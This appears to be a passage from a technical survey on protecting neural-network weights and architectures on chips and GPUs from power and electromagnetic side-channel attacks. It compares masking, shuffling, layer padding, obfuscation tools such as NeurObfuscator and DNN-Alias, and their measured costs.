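In a data centre, a technician with a key could leave a small recorder inside the shielded area and collect it later. Thiergart and colleagues try to prevent this by requiring at least two authorised people to be present whenever anyone is in the room. A manufacturer has no such control over a product in a customer's home. Horvath and colleagues acknowledge that shielding is harder against an attacker with physical access, and for this case they point to masking and shuffling, which change how the chip does the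 arithmetic.

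## Masking and shuffling the arithmetic to protect weights

To protect the weights from someone who can hold a probe against the chip, a designer has to change the computation so that the signal reveals little about the weights. Two approaches come from cryptography. Masking splits each weight into random shares, so that no single share depends on the weight. Shuffling and random delays leave the values unchanged but vary when the chip uses them.

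### One weight in two shares

Suppose that a weight w is 2, an input x is 3, and the chip calculates modulo 16, keeping only the remainder after division by 16. Before each run, the chip picks a random number w₁ from 0 to 15 and sets w₂ to w − w₁. Then

w = w₁ + w₂ (mod 16)

w·x = w₁·x + w₂·x (mod 16)

| Run | w₁ | w₂ | w₁·x | w₂·x | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 5 | 7 | 15 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 14 | 12 | 10 | 6 |
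| 3 | 7 | 11 | 5 | 1 | 6 |

The first share is random, and the second is equally likely to be any of the 16 values, whatever the weight is. In correlation power analysis, the attacker guesses a weight and uses it to predict a number inside the chip. The correct guess gives a product of 6, but the chip never handles that number as long as it keeps the shares apart.

The modulus has to be large enough to hold the final result. A layer that adds up many products of 8-bit numbers typically uses a 32-bit sum, so each share of an 8-bit weight also needs 32 bits, and two shares take eight times as much memory as the original weight. The method also requires integers. *Masking Feedforward Neural Networks Against Power Analysis Attacks* (Athanasiou, Wahl and colleagues, 2022) explains that splitting floating-point numbers loses too much precision, so it converts the weights to fixed-point numbers,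 which a chip can treat as integers.

### Weighted sums are easy, ReLU is not

A weighted sum consists only of multiplications and additions, so the chip can calculate it separately for each set of shares. This doubles the work if the inputs are public. After the first layer, however, the inputs themselves depend on secret weights and have to stay in shares too. Each product then becomes four:

(w₁ + w₂)(x₁ + x₂) = w₁x₁ + w₁x₂ + w₂x₁ + w₂x₂

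Three shares require nine products, and four require 16. *Double Strike* (2026) describes this quadratic growth as the trade-off for masking's provable security.

ReLU is harder to mask because it depends on the sign of the complete sum. In signed 4-bit arithmetic, the numbers 8 to 15 represent −8 to −1. Shares of 12 and 10 add up to 6 modulo 16, which is positive, while shares of 12 and 14 add up to 10, which represents −6. All of these shares are negative, so their signs don't determine the sign of the sum, and adding them would expose the value that the mask is meant to hide.

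The chip therefore converts the shares into Boolean shares, which combine bit by bit using exclusive or (XOR), an operation that gives 1 when two bits differ. It can then work on the sign bit without joining the shares, and convert the result back for the next layer. Assael and Elbaz-Vincent note in *Provably Secure and Area-Efficient Modular Addition over Boolean Shares* that masking adds much more overhead when a computation alternates between arithmetic and logic in this way.

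Athanasiou and colleagues count two operations for an ordinary ReLU and 174 for a masked one. The first convolution of the digit classifier does 25 multiplications per output. By the same counts, masking raises this convolution to about 200 operations per output, so the masked ReLU that follows takes almost as much work. In the first fully connected layer, which has 400 inputs, the masked ReLU adds only about 5% to the layer's work.

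In tests, masking made fully connected networks 5.4 to 5.6 times slower and two convolutional networks 2.3 and 3.3 times slower. The smaller slowdown for convolutions was attributed to more efficient memory access. All these figures depend on the shortcut of using one random number for all the weights in a layer. With a fresh random number for every weight, the fully connected networks ran about 30 times slower.

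### Combining the shares

Masking with two shares stops an attacker who examines one value at a time, but the two shares together still determine the weight. Suppose that a secret bit has two Boolean shares and that the signal is simply the number of shares equal to 1:

| Secret bit | Possible shares | Signal | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 0, or 1 and 1 | 0 or 2 | 1 | 1 |
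| 1 | 0 and 1, or 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The average signal is the same for both secrets, so an ordinary attack fails, but the variance differs. In a second-order attack, the attacker measures the variance by subtracting the average from each trace and squaring the result. If the chip handles the shares at different moments, the attacker first combines the two corresponding points of each trace.

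In *MaskedNet*, Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu (2019) tried both kinds of attack on their own protected design. The ordinary attack succeeded with 200 traces when the masking was off. With the masking on, it failed with 100,000 traces, but the second-order attack succeeded with about 3,700.

Extra shares help only if the measurements are noisy, because without noise an attacker could read every share and add them up. When the noise is strong, the number of traces needed grows roughly with the noise variance σ² for an unmasked value, σ⁴ for two shares and σ⁶ for three. If the noise variance is 100 times that of the signal, each additional share multiplies that number by about 100. The MaskedNet experiment used a test board with little noise, which partly explains why so few traces were enough.

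Neural networks make the noise easier to reduce because they reuse weights. The digit classifier's first convolution applies each weight at 784 positions. If the shares stay the same during a run, an attacker could combine 784 measurements of each share from a single trace, reducing the noise variance by a factor of up to 784.

In *Kraken*, Horvath and colleagues combined the leakage from two or three uses of the same weight to reduce the number of traces they needed. They used a technique that cryptographers developed to attack masking. The experiment shows that an attacker can exploit repeated use of a weight on a real GPU, but it isn't evidence that masking fails, because the target had no masking. A designer could respond by changing the shares more often, which would require more random numbers.

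Reusing one random mask across a layer makes masked software faster but weakens its protection. If each weight w is stored as w − r with the same random r, subtracting one stored value from another cancels r and leaves the difference between the two weights. Athanasiou and colleagues prove that their method is secure against an attacker who observes one intermediate value at a time, but the proof does not cover this attack, which combines two values.

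### Glitches

A mathematical proof usually treats each wire as having one value per step. In real circuits, signals arrive at slightly different times, and a wire may briefly take other values, called glitches, before it settles.

Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu (2020), in *BoMaNet*, give an example. Their circuit has to calculate a AND b while keeping both bits in shares, a₀ and a₁, b₀ and b₁. It combines products of the shares with a random bit r. If r arrives late, one wire briefly carries

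(a₀ AND b₀) XOR (a₀ AND b₁) = a₀ AND (b₀ XOR b₁) = a₀ AND b

Whenever a₀ is 1, this value equals the secret bit b. The designers prevent this leak by adding registers that hold each signal until the others have arrived. *ModuloNET* (Dubey, Ahmad and colleagues, 2022) also uses a stricter kind of proof, in which a probe on one wire is assumed to reveal every signal that has fed into that wire since the last register.

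Registers can cause leaks too. If one Boolean share overwrites the other, the bits that change are those where the secret value has a 1, so the emission depends on the secret's Hamming weight. A chip designer can keep the shares in separate registers, but a GPU programmer has less control because the compiler normally assigns the registers. The attacks on Jetson devices measured register updates.

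### Protected designs

Most masked designs run on field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips with reconfigurable circuits. These designs protect small digit classifiers in which every weight is −1 or 1.

| Design | Platform | Running time | Circuitry or memory | Largest first-order test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaskedNet | FPGA | 2.3× | 2.7× the logic blocks | Attack failed with 100,000 traces |
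| BoMaNet | FPGA | 1.035× | 5.9× the area | No leak after the input stage with 2 million traces |
| ModuloNET | FPGA | Less than 0.1% longer | 3.1× the logic blocks | No leak with 2 million traces on a smaller network, or with 10 million for a short part of a run |
| Athanasiou and colleagues | Software on ordinary processors | 2.3–5.6× | 2× the memory for values | No leak with 1 million traces, on a tiny network |

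MaskedNet splits the inputs instead of the weights, so an attacker who knows the original picture still can't predict the sums. It subtracts a random number from each pixel with ordinary arithmetic, which keeps the sign. The result is positive about 75% of the time for pixels brighter than 128 on a scale of 0 to 255, compared with 25% for darker pixels. The researchers tried to hide the sign with circuits that draw nearly constant power, but could still detect it after 40,000 traces.

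BoMaNet avoids this problem by using Boolean masking for the whole computation. This adds only 3.5% to the running time, but the baseline is very slow because it does one addition at a time. It takes 2.85 million clock cycles per picture, compared with 3,192 cycles for the unprotected version of MaskedNet. A masked addition in BoMaNet takes 100 cycles, so the chip works on 101 neurons in rotation to avoid waiting. Storing their unfinished sums accounts for most of the extra circuitry.

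ModuloNET adapts the neural network to the masking by training it to work with modular arithmetic. This removes the sign problem and lets the chip use low-overhead arithmetic masking for weighted sums. The design needs 43% fewer logic blocks than BoMaNet. Accuracy fell by 0.27 percentage points on handwritten digits and 0.77 on small colour photographs.

### Shuffling and random delays

*Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks* (2021) reports that Batina and colleagues, in *CSI NN*, suggested changing the order of the multiplications in each run. A neuron with n inputs can do its multiplications in n! orders, which is about 1.6 × 10²⁵ for a kernel with 25 weights.

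This number greatly overstates the protection, because the attacker doesn't have to guess the order. Each multiplication happens at a particular moment in one run out of 25, so the correlation at that moment falls to 1/25 of its original value. An attacker can recover part of the loss by adding up the signal over all 25 moments. The sum always includes the target multiplication, but also the noise from the other 24 moments. If the noise is independent and equally strong at each moment, the correlation falls only to 1/√25, or a fifth, of its original value.

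| Attack on a 25-weight kernel | Correlation | Traces for equal confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No shuffling | 0.01 | 200,000 |
| Shuffling, one moment | 0.0004 | 125 million |
| Shuffling, sum over all 25 moments | 0.002 | 5 million |

In general, shuffling n operations multiplies the number of traces needed by n² for a simple attack and by n for one that sums the signal over the whole window. Shuffling also makes running sums unpredictable, because the attacker doesn't know which products the chip has already added. The attacker may have to target the products instead, and can't distinguish weights such as 3 and 6 that way. If the chip shuffles only the order of the neurons, the running sum inside each neuron stays predictable.

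A random delay that moves an operation to one of n equally likely moments reduces the correlation by the same factors. But the delay also shifts everything after it, so an attacker may be able to undo it by aligning the traces on a recognisable feature, such as the start of a layer.

The shuffle itself can leak information. Programs often use the Fisher–Yates algorithm, which goes through a list and swaps each item with a randomly chosen one. If the emissions reveal these choices, the attacker can put the operations back in order. *Make Shuffling Great Again* (2025) proposes a version designed to resist side-channel attacks.

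Another form of hiding, MACPruning, skips some operations at random, so the same multiplication happens at different times in different runs. *Double Strike* describes an attack that defeats it. Hiding can still be useful combined with masking. *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks* (Dubey, Cammarota and colleagues, 2021) adds shuffling to a Boolean-masked design to impede a straightforward second-order attack. The masking alone multiplied the product of circuit area and running time by 4.7 to 5.4.

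### Existing chips and GPUs

No commercial GPU or neural network accelerator appears to offer masking or shuffling to protect a network's weights. Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *No TPU Left Behind*, point out that earlier defences require changes to the hardware, instruction set or compiler. Shuffling also relies on a chip doing its operations one after another, while GPUs and TPUs do many at once.

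Their own defence runs on an unmodified Edge TPU. The developer trains several versions of each layer's weights, and each run uses a random combination. With L layers and V versions of each, there are V^L combinations. Training uses a different combination for each batch of examples, so that any version of one layer works with any version of the next. It also increases the differences between versions. Accuracy changed by at most 1.3 percentage points, but inference took 2.6 to 5.6 times as long.

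On a small digit classifier with two versions per layer, the highest t-test score for the second layer fell from 312 to 101 with 100,000 traces. With eight versions, trained to differ much more, most of that layer's scores fell below the usual threshold of 4.5, though the highest was slightly above it. However, this test used only 20,000 traces, which alone would have reduced the scores by a factor of about 2.2, because t grows with the square root of the number of traces. The first layer still reached 42, which Kurian and colleagues attribute to leakage of the input.

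The protection is again weaker than the number of combinations suggests, because an attacker needs only one working version of each layer. For convolutions, the chip calculates every version in random order and discards all but one result. With three versions, an attack on one of them would lose at most two thirds of its correlation and need up to nine times as many traces. Kurian and colleagues measured the defence with t-tests and did not report trying to recover weights from a protected network.

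Nobody appears to have published a masked design for a GPU or a transformer. The floating-point weights common in language models don't split well into shares. Attention layers also multiply computed values by one another, so both factors would need masking. They use softmax too, which would be harder to mask than ReLU. Horvath and colleagues suggest masking and shuffling for GPUs but tested neither.

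Parallel hardware may need less protection against some attacks. *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* argues that if enough multipliers process the same input at once, an attacker can't extract the weights from the chip's total power consumption. A probe held over part of the chip can pick up emissions from fewer multipliers, so masking may still be necessary against local electromagnetic attacks.

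### What a leakage test shows

When a design passes a t-test, researchers have detected no difference in the average signal with a particular number of traces and measurement setup. More traces may reveal a leak. If a true difference gives an expected score of 2 with one million traces, the expected score with five million is about 4.5.

The test also detects only the kind of leak it measures. Athanasiou and colleagues found no difference in averages with a million traces, but they did find a second-order leak with the same number. Such a leak is normal for a design with two shares, and they used it to confirm that their equipment was sensitive enough. BoMaNet showed no second-order leak with a million traces, but one of its basic circuits did when the researchers tested 32 copies together at a slower clock speed.

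Long computations make thorough testing difficult. Recording two million traces of BoMaNet took a week, and computing one t-test plot took another three days. At the clock speed chosen for testing ModuloNET, one run of the full network took 1.9 seconds, and two million runs would have taken 44 days, so the researchers reduced the hidden layers from 1,024 neurons to 64, arguing that the hardware repeats the same steps for every neuron. Athanasiou and colleagues tested a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs. They also generated the random numbers on a separate computer, so the test didn't cover leaks from a generator on the chip.

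These tests used power measurements for all four masked designs in the table. A close electromagnetic probe can pick up local differences that disappear in the total power, particularly in circuits that depend on balancing two signals. ModuloNET treats power and electromagnetic attacks as equivalent in its proof but does not confirm this with a probe.

A design can also fail the test for a reason unrelated to the weights. BoMaNet exceeded the threshold while loading the picture, and the researchers attribute this to the input rather than the weights. To find out how well a design protects the weights, evaluators also need to try realistic attacks, including ones that combine measurements from several moments or several uses of a weight.

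Certification applies to a particular product and configuration, against attackers with assumed skills and resources. Established side-channel standards focus on cryptographic modules, so a certificate may cover the part of a chip that protects encryption keys but not the part that runs neural networks.

### What remains visible

None of these methods hides the architecture. BoMaNet treats only the weights and biases as secret, and ModuloNET assumes that the attacker already knows the hyperparameters. A masked network still runs the same layers in the same order, and how long each layer takes still depends on its size.

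Masking may even make some layers easier to identify. An ordinary ReLU runs so briefly that Liang and colleagues could barely see it in their traces, but the masked version takes 87 times as many operations. How long the masked version takes depends on the number of outputs, which would help an attacker work out the size of the layer before it. Shuffling the multiplications within a layer doesn't change how long the layer takes, and small random delays average out over repeated runs.

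## Disguising the architecture in the emitted signal

To hide the architecture, a designer has to change what the signal reveals about the layers, such as their number, order and duration, so that many architectures produce signals an observer can't tell apart. If a network has three layers and each could be any of ten types, there are 1,000 possible networks. A perfect disguise would give all of them the same trace, so even an attacker with unlimited noise-free recordings could only guess among them.

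### Looking alike and looking different

A designer can make different layers look alike in the emitted signal, or make the same network look different in every run. The first approach removes information, which an attacker can't recover by recording more or retraining a classifier. The second leaves the information in the signal but makes it harder to read.

Suppose that during every run, the software has a 50% chance of inserting a useless layer at each of several places in the network. A single recording would be confusing, but an attacker who can line up ten recordings can pick out most of the real layers. The real layers appear in every run, while a useless layer has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of appearing at the same place in all ten. If the developer instead makes the random choices once, before releasing the product, the same useless layers appear in every run, and comparing recordings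 doesn't distinguish them from the real ones.

### Padding layers to a common length

Suppose a network has three layers that take 2, 3 and 6 milliseconds. Padding each to 6 milliseconds raises the total from 11 to 18 milliseconds, an increase of 64%. The attacker can no longer tell which layer is longest, but can still count three layers. To hide the count as well, the developer could run every network as ten slots of 6 milliseconds, but this network would then take 60 milliseconds, more than five times the original 11.

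Allowing two lengths, 3 and 6 milliseconds, reduces the delay to 1 millisecond, or 9%, because only the first layer then needs padding. However, the attacker learns that the third layer is longer than the others.

The padding also has to look like real work. If a GPU waits, the drop in its signal shows where the layer ended. The GPU has to do useless calculations instead, which use energy as well as time.

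Luo, Duan and colleagues (2022), in *NNReArch*, made two different layers look alike in real electromagnetic traces. They used an open-source neural network accelerator on a programmable Xilinx chip, where a convolution appears as bursts of activity separated by stalls. Its duration is

M × (N × w + S)

where M is the number of bursts, N the number of spikes in each burst, w the width of a spike and S the length of a stall. The compiler can divide a layer into blocks in different ways, which changes these values but not the layer's output.

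One of the two layers had 256 input channels, 256 kernels and a 14×14 feature map, and the other had 128 input channels, 128 kernels and a 28×28 feature map. With 3×3 kernels, both need about 115.6 million multiplications. The researchers chose block sizes that gave both layers similar bursts, then added a pause of about 0.35 milliseconds to each of the first layer's stalls, after which they could no longer tell the traces apart. The pause works as padding because the signal already contains stalls.

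On VGG-19, an image classifier with 16 convolutional layers, disguising eight of those layers increased total convolution time by 15.4%. Another mode varies only the block sizes and adds 3.1%. This mode increases the number of possibilities an attacker has to check from 62,559 to 169,712. If each check took about two seconds, as in the Edge TPU attack, the search would take just under four days instead of a day and a half.

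Luo and colleagues judged security by the number of possible networks and didn't train an attacker on disguised traces. Training wouldn't help where two traces really match. But if each of the eight disguised layers had two plausible readings, there would be only 256 candidate networks, and the attacker could discard those whose layers don't fit together.

In *DNN-Alias*, Ahmadi, Alrahis and colleagues (2023) tried to balance layers on an ordinary GPU. Their tool splits long layers into shorter ones and inserts extra layers, so that the steps become more alike in running time and memory traffic. Large differences remain. In ResNet-20, for example, the standard deviation of the steps' running times fell by only 32%.

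### Extra layers that leave the output unchanged

Liang and colleagues suggest inserting ten ReLU layers between two convolutions. The output stays the same because replacing negative values with zero a second time has no effect:

max(0, max(0, x)) = max(0, x)

They didn't test the idea. Since ReLUs barely show in their traces, an eavesdropper might mistake ten of them for some other layer. But an attacker who recognised ten ReLUs in a row would know that at least nine were redundant.

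Maia and colleagues tested additions that are harder to dismiss. They inserted convolutions, normalisations and pooling steps that ran on a copy of the data and produced results the network never used. Their classifier still labelled these steps correctly, but the attack built them into the reconstructed network because the signal doesn't show where each step's output goes. The delay grew in proportion to the work added. They don't report how many errors the extra steps caused, and their attacker didn't try to get around the defence.

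Li, He and colleagues (2021), in *NeurObfuscator*, automated this kind of disguise. Their tool can change a network in eight ways without affecting its output. Splitting a convolution with 16 kernels into two with eight each, for example, gives the same results once the software joins the two outputs. They measured the cost of several changes on single layers:

| Change | Extra time for the layer |
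|---|---|
| Run the following ReLU and batch normalisation separately | 14–15% |
| Split the layer in two | 21–27% |
| Split the layer in four | 38–49% |
| Insert a convolution that copies its input | 39–89% |
| Add the output of a convolution whose weights are all zero | 70–130% |

These changes add too much running time for a developer to alter every layer. The tool searches for the combination that makes an attack's results as inaccurate as possible within a limit on running time. For ResNet-18, a 2% increase in running time was enough to raise the edit distance to 2.44 per layer, or 44 corrections for a network that the researchers count as 18 layers. The tool can also disguise layer sizes. In one test, the attack recovered 207 input and 93 output channels for a convolution that had 64 and 128.

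An edit distance of 2.44 is worse than the 1 an attacker would get by submitting an empty list, but it can exaggerate the protection. If a developer put one useless layer after every real one, the edit distance would also be 1, yet an attacker who knew the rule could delete every second layer and recover the exact sequence. Li and colleagues tested their tool only against attackers trained on undisguised networks.

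### Attackers who learn the disguise

In *NeuroUnlock* (Ahmadi, Alrahis and colleagues, 2022), the attacker has a copy of NeurObfuscator. The attacker generates random networks, disguises them and records the layers that an ordinary attack recovers from each. A model of the kind used to translate languages then learns to turn the disguised sequences back into the originals. On 200 new networks, the model reduced the average edit distance from 0.62 to 0.20, or one correction for every five layers.

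The researchers also built ReDLock, a defence that is harder to reverse because it chooses its changes at random. For every layer, it applies each of three changes with 50% probability. It produces 20 disguised versions of the network and keeps the one that an ordinary attack recovers least accurately. The developer does this once, so the product runs the same version every time.

These are average results for standard image classifiers such as VGG-11 and ResNet-20. An ordinary attack on the undisguised networks had an edit distance of about 0.05.

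| Defence | Extra running time | Edit distance, ordinary attack | Edit distance after NeuroUnlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurObfuscator | 37% | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| ReDLock | About 100% | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| DNN-Alias | Limit of 20% or 60% | 1.8 | 0.9 |

NeurObfuscator did much worse here than in its developers' ResNet-18 test, and took far more time. The two tests used different networks and GPUs, so its protection may depend heavily on both.

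DNN-Alias has the best scores, but it may not have faced an equally well-prepared attacker. NeuroUnlock needs a copy of the disguising tool to generate its training examples. In the DNN-Alias paper, Ahmadi and colleagues don't list the tool among the attacker's resources or say whether they retrained NeuroUnlock on networks disguised by DNN-Alias.

DNN-Alias also made the recovered architecture less useful for fooling a VGG-11 network with altered pictures. A surrogate with the architecture recovered from the undisguised network fooled it 98% of the time. With DNN-Alias in place, the success rate fell to 0.2%, and NeuroUnlock raised it to 51%. But a surrogate based on ResNet-34, a publicly available design, succeeded 88% of the time. An attacker could therefore have done better by ignoring the side channel and trying a few well-known networks than by using NeuroUnlock to undo the disguise.

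The tests of NeurObfuscator, ReDLock and DNN-Alias all used records from GPU profiling tools instead of emissions. A profiler favours the attacker in one respect, because it gives exact, noise-free totals for each step. But an antenna also picks up how the signal changes within a step, such as the arc by which Liang and colleagues recognised convolutions, and balancing the totals may not hide that shape. Nobody appears to have tested these defences against an antenna or a probe.

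### Merging steps and varying the software

Merging neighbouring steps is an attractive defence because it usually saves time, but Xiao and colleagues found that ModelSpy could learn to recognise merged steps.

A developer can also change how the software computes a layer. According to *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, compiler optimisations and hardware scheduling already make traces less predictable, but a developer can't rely on this. When Li and colleagues had a compiler optimise the same convolution three times, with 200, 400 and 800 trials, it chose the same method each time. They then changed the method by hand in three ways, one of which made the layer much slower.

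ModelSpy provides indirect evidence that this kind of protection would last only until the attacker had examples to train on. An unfamiliar software library cut its layer accuracy to 66.9%, but after training on both libraries it did as well on TensorFlow as a version trained on TensorFlow alone.

Private software, which Maia and colleagues suggest but didn't test, might work well at first, but the protection would weaken if the software leaked or an attacker found a way to run other networks on it.

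### A second network on the same GPU

Xiao and colleagues suggest running dummy inferences alongside the real one so that their signals overlap, but they didn't test this against ModelSpy. The earlier work they cite in support is about detecting hidden cryptocurrency mining on GPUs. Liang and colleagues also suggest running a second, small network, but didn't test it either.

The closest available evidence comes from Maia and colleagues, who recorded a GTX 1080 while it ran other calculations in the background. Light background work made little difference to their classifier's accuracy, but accuracy fell below 50% when background work used 45% to 50% of the GPU, about as much as the most demanding network under attack. A stress test that kept the whole GPU busy distorted the signal completely.

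The researchers trained this classifier only on clean recordings. A better-prepared attacker would train it on recordings that include background work, which should recover some of the lost accuracy. The stress test may be harder to overcome, because a GPU that is already fully busy has little room to draw more power when a new layer starts. However, this evidence applies to the power cable. The emission from the memory clock follows memory traffic, which could still vary while total power stays nearly constant.

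The same dummy network should run every time, because if the dummy changes while the real network stays the same, an attacker can look for the pattern that all the recordings share. The dummy should also be a plausible product, with about as many layers as the real network, so that an attacker who separates the two signals still doesn't know which network is real.

A full-size dummy could roughly double the computation. Xiao and colleagues warn that the longer inference times could cost AI companies money, and Maia and colleagues mention higher power consumption and possible wear on the GPU.

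### Smaller inputs and batches

A lightly loaded GPU emits a weaker and less steady signal. Maia and colleagues suggest processing one image at a time where possible, and Liang and colleagues suggest shrinking the images. Shrinking has some experimental support, since Liang and colleagues could not make out the layers with 28×28 images.

Small batches use a GPU inefficiently, and a network may make more mistakes when its input is less detailed. Both measures also protect only against particular equipment. Maia and colleagues expect that a better sensor would work with smaller batches, and the close-range attack on the Jetson Nano recognised networks processing one picture at a time. An attacker could also average repeated runs to strengthen a weak signal.

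### Treating the architecture as public

Developers can instead concentrate on protecting the weights and assume that attackers know the architecture. Several of the masked designs already take this approach, which is similar to how cryptographers publish a cipher and keep only the key secret.

A developer whose product uses a published design loses almost nothing by assuming that attackers know the architecture, and avoids relying on a disguise that a later attack might undo, as NeuroUnlock did to NeurObfuscator. They should test the network against altered pictures made with a model that has exactly the same architecture, since an attacker might have one.

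The choice among the remaining defences depends on how close an attacker can get. Horvath and colleagues suggest masking or shuffling against a probe and metal shielding against a distant antenna. The shielding would also weaken the signals that reveal the architecture. Since nobody has shown a practical way to recover weights from across a room, an eavesdropper next door currently poses little risk to a company that treats its architecture as public.

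The assumption is harder to accept for a company whose main advantage is an unusual design. A competitor with its own data could train the same design without ever seeing the original weights. Hiding the architecture also makes the weights harder to recover, because an attacker has to know the architecture first. Such a company might reasonably accept a slowdown of a few per cent to disguise its architecture, as long as it doesn't rely on the disguise to protect its weights.
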